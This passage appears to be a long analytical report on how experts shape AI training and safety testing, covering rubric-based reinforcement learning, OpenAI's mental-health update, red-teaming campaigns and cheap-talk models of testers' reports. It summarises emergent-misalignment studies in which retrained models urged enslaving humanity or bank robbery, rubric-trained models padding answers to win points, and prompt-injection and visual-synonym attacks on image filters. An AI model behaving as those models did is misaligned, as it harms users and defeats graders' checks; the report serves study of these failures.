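| A judge model's mark from 1 to 10, given only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
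| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the model's, and the 1.1-point gap is too small to mean much. The researchers concluded that human guidance still matters because the model wrote better rubrics when it had a reference answer. Scale AI sells expert-written data, so it had no commercial reason to find that a model could write rubrics as well as doctors. However, the exam, HealthBench, also consisted of physicians' rubrics. It measured how well the trained models met those physicians' criteria, which isn't quite the same as giving good medical advice.

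If the result holds for larger models, a developer could pay a few experts for reference answers and have a model write the criteria. Each expert would then influence more of the training, and the developer could hire fewer of them without any drop in the scores.

### What a model learns from a checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, examined how heavy training against rubrics changes a model's answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, using a strong grader, and had three leading models of early 2026 judge its answers against those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

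The judges also rated individual qualities on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones.

A likely cause is that most criteria reward an answer for including something. Such criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics the researchers sampled and 76.1% in HealthBench. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can ramble or mislead. A model can earn the points for safety by adding a standard line about seeing a doctor. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as overfitting to a "point estimate", because the model learns to satisfy a rubric that is only one attempt to describe quality.

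These findings deserve somewhat less weight because the training rubrics came from an automatically generated collection, the judges were models, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The researchers also describe the link between inclusion criteria and bad answers as a correlation. HealthBench, which physicians wrote, shows the same tendency, though less strongly, so human-written rubrics seem to have the problem too.

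The grader matters as well as the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker, cheaper grader, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly earned medical points early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. Even if an expert specifies exactly what she wants, the model can earn points for answers that don't provide it.

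A medical test built by Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, gives another reason to doubt that a rubric describes what an expert would do. The test has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. To find a sensible passing mark, they had doctors from leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. On average the doctors met about 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on the full test.

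The doctors and the models had different graders, so this doesn't prove that the models were better. But it suggests that physicians list everything a careful answer might contain when they write criteria, and include only some of it when they answer a question. A model trained on such criteria would learn to give more exhaustive answers than the doctors who wrote the criteria would, and the patient might be worse off.

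### Why 20,000 ratings can be worth 200

Suppose that instead of two experts who disagree about a penalty, a developer has 40 experts rate 500 answers each and wants to know what their profession as a whole would think. The resulting 20,000 ratings are less informative than 20,000 independent ratings would be, because ratings by the same person resemble one another. An expert who dislikes overconfident answers will mark them down throughout the 500.

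Statisticians measure this resemblance with ρ (rho), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between raters. It is 0 when the experts are interchangeable and 1 when each expert gives every answer the same rating, in which case a second rating from the same expert adds no information.

Suppose each of n ratings has a variance of σ², and each expert supplies m of them. If the ratings were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. But each rating also shares ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others by the same person, so the variance of the average is really (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise average, the effective sample size, is therefore:

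n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20,000 ratings, 500 per expert and ρ = 0.2, that is 20,000 / 100.8, or about 198.

| Experts | Ratings by each | Total ratings | ρ | Effective sample size | Margin of error for a 50% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 198 | ±7.0 points |
| 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 1,852 | ±2.3 points |
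| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.02 | 1,821 | ±2.3 points |

If 40 experts have produced 20,000 ratings, having the same people do ten times as much work adds almost no information. Spreading those 20,000 ratings over 400 experts makes the sample about nine times as informative for the same number of paid hours, though the developer would have to recruit and train ten times as many people.

The value of ρ matters a great deal, and 0.2 is only an assumption. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) hints that it can be much lower. Of the variation in physicians' verdicts, 15.8% depended on which criterion they were applying and 81.8% on the particular case, and tests for differences between individual physicians found none. But those physicians were deciding whether an answer met an existing criterion. Experts probably differ more consistently when they choose the criteria and weights,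 because those choices reflect their views on matters like bedside manner or legal caution.

The formula also assumes that the 40 are a random sample of their profession. They are volunteers, so even the figure of 200 makes them seem more representative than they are.

The other 19,800 ratings are still useful for training, because they help a reward model predict quite precisely what these 40 people would prefer. But they add little information about what the rest of the profession would prefer, and a developer could easily mistake the model's consistency for a professional consensus.

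### OpenAI's mental-health training

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is an unusually detailed account of how experts changed a product. It deals with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may be thinking of suicide, or who have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

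OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on this project, writing ideal answers to mental-health prompts, analyzing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models and giving general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior in such conversations and had outside experts review them. It used the guides to train the model and measure its progress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update went live on October 3.

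OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Automated tests: answers that met OpenAI's standard, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings: drop in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Real use: estimated drop in answers below the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

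OpenAI chose hard conversations for the automated tests, so the 27% doesn't mean that the earlier model failed most users in distress. All three methods showed an improvement, which was very likely real, but its size is harder to judge. In the automated tests, substandard answers about psychosis and mania fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians found a 39% drop. But the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI gave no clinician ratings for that version, so nobody outside the company can use one method to check the other.

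The same network of clinicians apparently set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. Its members wrote ideal answers and helped to produce OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI described the review of more than 1,800 answers by psychiatrists and psychologists as part of the same work. OpenAI also called the clinicians who graded the results "independent", which may mean that they were independent of the company's staff or that they had taken no part in the training. It said that each clinician did one or more of the four kinds of work, but not how many did both the writing and the rating.

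The overlap matters because a psychologist who has written an ideal reply to a frightened user will naturally like a reply that resembles it. The ratings would then show that the model had learned the network's style. A clinician from a different tradition might think the model should gently probe a delusion instead of contradicting it, and rate the same replies lower. Even within the network, clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI could settle most of this cheaply by having clinicians from outside the network rate a sample without knowing which model wrote which answer. Tracking whether users in distress went on to get help would be a better but slower check.

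The standard the clinicians wrote for one model also applies to later ones. OpenAI's regular safety review before release now includes tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which the clinicians helped to write, and OpenAI has reported results for GPT-5.1.

### How far narrow training data spreads

Several experiments suggest that training data on one subject can affect a model's answers well beyond that subject, at least when the data is deliberately bad. An expert who writes about depression or tax law may therefore influence answers on other topics too.

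Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o, which had rarely written insecure code, on examples of code with security holes. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026) ("Misaligned large language models may spread harm across tasks") reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. It argued, for example, that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

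Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tried the same thing at OpenAI with bad advice in place of bad code. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it misbehave in others. A version trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones.

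They then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and when 75% were wrong for code. The researchers had also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with toxic characters in its original training text. This pattern grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, before the model failed any of their behavioral tests.

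Their experiment with reinforcement learning is closer to how rubrics work. A grader rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in one field, and the model became broadly misaligned. It was trained only on scores for its own answers, not on wrong answers written by others.

For several reasons, these experiments are weak evidence that ordinary expert error, such as a carelessly written rubric, could turn a chatbot malicious.

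- In the advice experiments, a model wrote thousands of wrong answers to order. An expert's honest mistakes are scattered, and they sit among many correct answers by the same person.
- Purpose seems to matter. Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier version of the research, reported that the effect disappeared when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. A doctor who misremembers a dose isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the text she writes won't read as if she were.
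- The proportions are different. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, against medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 28 contradicted the guideline and 67 had no basis in it. That is just under 10% together, and a criterion without a guideline behind it may still be right.
- When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary writing by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was already slightly incoherent or the original one was already slightly misaligned.

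The effect is also easy to reverse in the laboratory. About 120 examples of secure code returned the insecure-code model to normal, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Developers usually train on a lot of good data along with the bad, although *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing in unrelated ordinary conversations only slightly reduced the misalignment.

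Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that bad advice brings out the nasty ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this and argues that the spread is predictable. It reports that answers tend to be worse when a question is closer to the training data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmful behavior across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open, partly because each explanation rests on a different mix of models and data.

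If distance matters, an honest but mistaken criterion about chest pain would mostly damage answers about chest pain and similar complaints. Those errors could still harm patients, and they would be harder to notice than a chatbot recommending bank robbery. The experiments are more relevant to a contractor who deliberately submits wrong answers or pastes in plausible text from another model without checking it. Reviewers could miss either, since subtly wrong answers look much like good ones.

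## From a red teamer's report to a change in the model

The employees who decide how to respond to a red teamer's report also make most of the decisions before the red teamer starts work, so the results of outside testing depend heavily on insiders.

### The steps of a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI organizes a red-teaming campaign, a test limited to one system or one kind of risk. Staff first decide what to test, using some "threat modeling", which means working out who might use the model to harm whom, and how. OpenAI's staff usually set the priorities because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities the developers expect. For GPT-4 they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3 they were more concerned about misinformation and bias in its images. Outside testers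 can then suggest other areas.

If no employee thinks of a risk, OpenAI won't recruit anyone to look for it, though a curious tester may still come across it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. The scores cover only written promises, so a company that explores widely without promising to would also do badly. OpenAI did ask its GPT-4o testers to explore.

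Staff next choose a group of testers and the version of the model they will test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do and leaves time to change its training, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. A version with safeguards shows which attacks still work. Only the released product includes the full system, such as the monitoring that detects abusive accounts, but by then the public is already using it. The ten people in the first phase of GPT-4o testing could send the model only one message per conversation, so they couldn't have found faults that appear only in long conversations.

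The model version can even change during a test. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, was testing ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and runs programs for the user. Partway through, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card for the agent, its scores on the affected questions fell below those of o3, an older model. SecureBio noticed because the change was so large, but a smaller one might have gone unnoticed and made the agent look safer than it was.

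Testers also receive instructions and a reporting format. OpenAI often leaves the instructions open when it wants to discover new risks, and specifies the topics and types of attacker when it wants to examine known ones. A typical report contains the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and the tester's reasons for choosing that level. The format makes it easy to compare hundreds of reports and reuse the prompts, but it works less well for faults that are slight in any one answer and become noticeable only over many conversations. A tester who feels a model has become too eager to agree with her may not find any single answer she would rate "high". Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that reporting will have to change as conversations grow longer and models use more tools.

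Finally, staff compare the findings with OpenAI's policies, including its rules for users and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. At this stage, the tester's "high" rating is only advice.

Before anyone can fix a fault, it has to lie in an area OpenAI tests, a red teamer has to recognize it, the version they use has to contain it, the report has to capture it, and staff have to consider it a problem. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, 0.8^5, or 33%, of faults meet all five. The 80% is invented, but it illustrates how a process can lose most faults without anyone suppressing a report.

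### How a few findings become many tests

Human testing is slow and expensive, so OpenAI tries to reuse what testers find. DALL·E 3 is its best-documented early example. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, a language model writes the detailed prompt that DALL·E 3 receives. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found ways to obtain sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on some of the testers' prompts. It then used GPT-4 to check whether the language model either refused each request or rewrote it enough to make it harmless. OpenAI could repeat these tests on later versions without calling the testers back.

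OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives a slightly different account. It lists early users' prompts and GPT-4-written prompts as the two main sources for OpenAI's internal tests, and doesn't list red teamers separately. Both accounts can be true if GPT-4 based its prompts on red teamers' examples, but the red teamers' share of the final tests is unclear.

The tests also have the same gaps as the seeds. If 50 seed prompts all concern nudity, 10,000 variations on them will mostly concern nudity too. If GPT-4 doesn't recognize a certain kind of harmful request, it probably won't write examples of it or catch the failures.

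Some findings lead to a new safeguard as well as a new test. Visual synonyms also worked on early versions of DALL·E 3. A request for "red liquid" could produce something that looked like blood, which a filter that checks only the text of requests can't easily catch. OpenAI concluded it needed several layers of protection. For sexual content, it combined refusals and blocklists with a filter that checks the finished image.

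OpenAI measured the image filter by the probability that it would score a randomly chosen sexual image higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would give 50%. The first version scored 98.4% on a set labeled as red-team data, but only 63.7% on a set labeled "alpha", OpenAI's term for its early trial with users. After OpenAI adjusted the training settings, corrected many mislabeled images and added composite pictures in which only a fifth of the area was offensive, the scores rose to 98.8% and 85.1%. With only the red-team set, the company might have thought that the first version was nearly finished. OpenAI didn't explain how it assembled the sets, so the red-team images may simply have been easier to classify. But the gap is a good reason to test safeguards on ordinary users' material as well as on red teamers' discoveries.

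### A fix that left the fault in the model

After testing showed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated a user's voice, OpenAI trained it on example answers spoken in a few preset voices created with actors. It also built a filter that checks the model's voice against the chosen one as the model speaks, and blocks the output if they don't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation from the chosen voice. About 4% of the outputs it flagged in English and 5% in other languages were false alarms.

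Those tests contained many deliberate mismatches. Imitation is rare in ordinary use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms there. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter might end more non-English conversations than necessary. It also said that unintentional imitation "still exists as a weakness of the model". The filter stops most users from hearing the imitation, but the model can still produce it, so anyone who uses the model without the filter loses that protection.

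Red teamers' data also prompted OpenAI to build several other tests for GPT-4o, and it used some of their findings to generate artificial examples. It reported how an early version and the released one handled questions about a speaker:

| What the model should do | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a person from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identify the speaker of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
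| Refuse to guess traits such as intelligence, but give a hedged answer about traits such as accent | 60% | 84% |

The released version was much better, but it still failed to identify the speaker of a famous quotation 17% of the time. A red teamer looking for privacy problems might not report that, because an unnecessary refusal doesn't harm anyone's privacy. OpenAI found the problem because it tested separately for excessive caution.

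### The GPT-5 campaigns

By August 2025 OpenAI was running much larger campaigns. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours in total testing GPT-5, or about 12 hours each on average. OpenAI described the results of two of the campaigns in some detail in the model's system card.

In one red-teaming exercise, 25 people with experience in defense, intelligence, law enforcement or security tried to get help planning violent attacks. Each prompt went to both GPT-5's reasoning version and o3, and the testers rated the two answers without knowing which model wrote which. They considered GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, partly because it gave less detail. OpenAI also used the data to refine its safeguards.

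OpenAI gave a range of 63.7% to 66.5% for that result. A range that narrow would require about 4,450 independent comparisons, or roughly 178 from each tester. If differences between testers accounted for a tenth of the variation, the effective sample size would be only about 240, and the margin of error would be 6 points instead of 1.4. OpenAI adjusted the ratings for differences between users and conversations, which may have corrected some of this. GPT-5 would still be ahead with the wider margin. But the comparison was relative, so it doesn't measure how often either model gave an attacker something useful.

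The other campaign dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's links to other services. They reported 47 findings, from which OpenAI identified 10 "notable issues". It changed some of its safeguards before release and planned further work on other risks.

OpenAI didn't explain what happened to the other 37. Some were probably duplicates or too minor to matter, as in any security test. But staff could also dismiss an important finding at this stage, and outsiders can't tell whether the sorting was done well or how many of the ten issues remained when OpenAI released the model to the public.

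### Asking experts what a model can do

Red teaming shows whether a model's safeguards hold. To learn how much harm the model could do if they failed, developers use expert probing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes expert probing as a supplement to standard tests, which can miss things a specialist would notice in realistic work.

OpenAI recruited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to test ChatGPT agent. Each spent three to five hours with a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. They asked it to find and troubleshoot laboratory protocols, download genomes, use biological design tools and disguise purchases of dangerous materials. They then filled in a survey about how well it had done, how much it would help people with different levels of skill, and how it compared with other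 models and resources.

OpenAI reported that the experts rated the agent's success on the tasks they attempted at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. The agent did about as well as a specialist on knowledge questions but worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches. The experts thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Someone without that experience would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were more worried about a resourceful beginner who kept trying.

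The 7.7 average is weak evidence. It comes from seven people who each worked three to five hours, and it would have dropped by 0.7 if one of them had given a 3 instead of an 8. OpenAI didn't publish the spread of the scores or say what score would have counted as alarming. The experts also had to guess how a beginner would do, which is hard because an expert can fill in a missing step without noticing that it's missing. Their written judgments are more useful, because they can show that a wrong detail would set someone back by months, which a multiple-choice test can't.

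OpenAI also had evidence from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences. Its experts tried to design new biological threats with the model and found that it summarized the published literature well but didn't help much with designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous. SecureBio gave the agent ten difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made it easy for the agent to look better. The result is still informative, because SecureBio picked hard virology questions the same way and the agent failed those.

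OpenAI treated the agent as "High" risk for biological and chemical weapons, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but chose the category as a precaution because earlier models had already come close and this one was slightly better. The experts' opinion of what a novice could do probably wouldn't have justified the label on its own. The label required extra safeguards but didn't stop the release.

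GPT-5 also received the "High" label, mainly because OpenAI wanted to be ready for more capable updates. A panel of experts had devised their own biological scenarios, worked through them with a helpful-only version of the model, and scored how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI says it included the results in its overall assessment for deployment but doesn't say how much they counted, so nobody outside the company can tell whether more alarming results would have led to a different decision.

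### Testing in 2026

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on April 23, 2026. The company had run its usual safety tests, commissioned red teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, and collected feedback on real tasks from nearly 200 early-access partners. The partners presumably used the model for their ordinary work, so they could find many everyday faults that seven biosecurity experts would miss, but they had no particular reason to try dangerous requests.

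SecureBio tested several versions of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the version SecureBio understood to be the launch candidate, and for a copy without safeguards or trained refusals. Testers seldom publish such details, and without them readers can't know whether the results apply to the model on sale. SecureBio still had to rely on what it was told about which version would launch.

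GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on SecureBio's test of practical virology problems without OpenAI's Codex software. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported a median specialist score of 22.1% on a set of SecureBio's virology questions. If the two sets are comparable, the model did more than twice as well as a typical specialist. This benchmark score can show that the model knows a lot of virology, but not whether a beginner could follow its advice in a laboratory. As models outscore specialists on written questions, the uncertainty shifts to how much a person could do with the answers, which expert probing addresses more directly than a benchmark does.

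### Warnings that didn't stop a release

Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 before its release. More than 70 Microsoft specialists took part, and software produced almost a million hostile conversations. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and sells access to its models, so it has a stake in the result. The team concluded that GPT-5's reasoning version was at least as safe as o3 in most respects, but that it could respond better in some situations where a user seemed to be in mental or emotional distress.

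OpenAI reported this finding in the system card, said it had found similar weaknesses in earlier models, and released GPT-5 anyway. In October 2025 it released the mental-health update, which greatly improved such answers in its own tests.

It isn't clear that withholding GPT-5 would have protected anyone, because its users would have stayed with older models that had similar weaknesses, and GPT-5 was probably safer in other ways. The timing of the fix is easier to criticize, because OpenAI knew about the weakness before August but users in distress didn't get the fix until October. It is unknown whether Microsoft's finding sped up the update, since OpenAI already knew about the problem.

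Microsoft could advise OpenAI but had no published power to delay the model. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' safety policies didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Low scores were to be expected, since the researchers measured these young companies against practices from industries like aviation and nuclear power. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, which suggests that developers could have scored higher. Some may have changed their policies since.

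### The "security theater" charge

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against the practice. It examines six exercises from the first wave of chatbots, covering GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Testers found problematic behavior in every exercise, yet none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the organizers published examples of the harmful behavior, and organizers often described their remedies in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they worked.

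The researchers also noted that employees who test a model may never recommend blocking its release because they have a conflict of interest. Outside testers are more likely to recommend blocking it but often lack the power to do so.

They applied the phrase "security theater" only to the use of red teaming as an answer to every possible risk. They noted that in all six cases, red teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods had missed. They relied on public information, so they couldn't see fixes that companies had made privately.

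That nobody canceled a release is only weak evidence that red teaming is for show. A developer can reasonably release a model after fixing the faults testers found, but it can also release one after ignoring them, and outsiders can't tell which happened unless the developer publishes what it found and what it changed. OpenAI has since published more of this, including figures on GPT-4o's voice filter, so the criticism is less true of OpenAI now than it was of the industry in 2023.

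Later interviews describe how testing can become a formality inside an organization. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) spoke to 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a finding that requires a redesign can delay the product, so managers have a reason not to want it.

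One participant worked for an outside firm that tested weather-prediction software. His team broke into the system behind it and paused its sensors. The defending engineers, known as the blue team, couldn't fix the flaw because it was part of the basic design. Managers ordered the attackers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. Another participant, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary language. An engineer at an online retailer said her company didn't want to be the least compliant with safety rules, so it aimed to be the second least.

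These interviews are better evidence of how such pressure works than of how common it is among frontier developers. Ren and colleagues recruited through social media and referrals, more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and several worked on products such as a virtual fitting room. Still, late testing makes serious problems harder to fix at any developer. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four phases, starting with early versions, which left more time for changes than a final check would have.

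*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless the organization tracks the problems that testers find, ranks them by risk, fixes them, and checks that the fixes don't cause new problems. The paper doesn't expect an organization to fix everything. By its standard, OpenAI's work on GPT-4o's voice was more than performative, since OpenAI built a safeguard, measured it and disclosed a side effect. The prompt-injection campaign for GPT-5 is harder to judge because OpenAI published no results for the individual fixes.

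OpenAI has kept a more complete record at least once. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organizations have the computing power for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the experiment. OpenAI says it recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. It could do the same for red teamers' findings. Publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but OpenAI could publish how many findings it accepted, rejected and postponed, and add the details after fixing each weakness. Outsiders could then learn what became of the other 37 prompt-injection reports.

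## When an expert gains by shading a report

A developer's staff can only sort the findings that testers send them, and testers have some freedom over how serious a finding sounds. A tester who thinks a fault is moderate might call it minor to please the client, or severe to make sure it gets fixed. Either way, she would be shading her report, which means writing something somewhat different from what she believes in order to get a result she wants.

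Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of advice from people with a stake in the listener's decision, such as stockbrokers, management consultants and political advisers. The models show when such an adviser gains by shading a report and how much a sensible listener can still learn from it, but not how often advisers shade their reports.

### Averages reward exaggeration

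Suppose five testers rate a model's danger from 0 to 10. Four say 5. The fifth believes the answer is 8 and wants the final score to be as close to 8 as possible.

| How the developer combines the ratings | She reports 8 | She reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with four others at 5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean, with 49 others at 5 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Median, with either group | 5 | 5 |

She would have to report 20 to raise the mean to 8 when the other four report 5, so her best option is 10, the top of the scale. Reporting 10 instead of 8 raises the mean by 0.4 points in a group of five and by 0.04 in a group of 50. A small risk of embarrassment, or a dislike of lying, could easily outweigh a gain of 0.04 points. Larger groups therefore make honesty easier, but only if few members have the same motive. If ten of the 50 testers believe 8 and all ten report 10 while the other 40 report 5, the mean again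 rises from 5.6 to 6.0.

Panels can be small enough for one shaded report to matter. Seven biosecurity experts rated ChatGPT agent, for example, though there is no sign that any of them exaggerated.

Using the median, the middle rating when all are in order, removes the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose an expert's honest rating is 8. If the median is below 8, raising her rating to 10 leaves it unchanged, and lowering her rating can't bring it closer to 8. If her rating is the median, she already has the score she wants. Honesty is therefore her best choice whatever the others do, provided that she cares only about the final score and always prefers it closer to her own figure. The number of raters should also be odd, because the median of an even number of ratings is usually the average of the middle two. With ratings of 4, 5, 8 and 10, the person who said 8 could raise the median from 6.5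 to 7.5 by saying 10.

The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far away the other ratings are, or why. The tester who said 8 may be the only one of the five who noticed that the model supplies a missing step in a laboratory protocol. If so, her rating should count for more than the other four together, but taking the median discards it. Using the highest rating instead would let any single tester decide the result and would reward exaggeration the most. A developer would do better to ask the tester who gave the lone 8 for evidence.

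Taking the median also encourages testers to report the score they want, which may differ from the score they believe is right. If a tester thinks the danger is 8 but wants the official score to be 5, the median gives her no reason to report 8.

### Why a known motive makes a report vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this kind of conflict, in which an adviser knows the truth but wants a somewhat different decision from the one the listener would make. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without penalty and can't prove it.

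Suppose the true risk from a fault is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A tester knows the true risk. A manager, who doesn't, sets the official rating and wants it to equal the true risk. The tester wants the rating to be 0.1 below the true risk, perhaps to please the client, and the manager knows this. Each person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the official rating and the one they want.

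Precise reports can't last when the tester gains by understating the risk. If the manager took the tester's figures at face value, the tester would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4. The manager would learn to add 0.1, so the tester would report 0.3, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any stable outcome, where neither person gains by changing tactics, the manager can learn from the report only which of a few ranges contains the true risk.

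With two ranges, "low" means a risk below some cut-off c and "high" means a risk above it. On hearing "low", the manager's best rating is the middle of that range, c/2. On hearing "high", it is (1 + c)/2. For the tester to report honestly on both sides of the cut-off, she has to be indifferent between these two ratings when the risk is exactly c. The rating she wants is then c − 0.1, which must lie halfway between them:

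c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.7, so the manager takes "low" as 0.35 and "high" as 0.85. If the risk is 0.65, the tester wants a rating of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, and she truthfully says "low". If the risk is 0.75, she wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, and she truthfully says "high". A cut-off of 0.5 wouldn't work because the manager would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a tester who knew the risk was 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, and falsely say "low".

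Lecture notes by Dean (2017), *Cheap Talk*, extend the derivation to any number of ranges. If the tester's lean is b, the same condition at each boundary makes every range 4b narrower than the one below it. The widths must add up to 1, so with N ranges the top one has a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That has to be greater than zero, which means:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so the maximum is two ranges. The table gives the maximum for other leans. The manager's typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

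| Tester's lean (b) | Most ranges possible | Boundaries | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

By this formula, a red teamer's ratings of low, medium and high can all keep distinct meanings only if the red teamer's bias is less than a twelfth of the scale.

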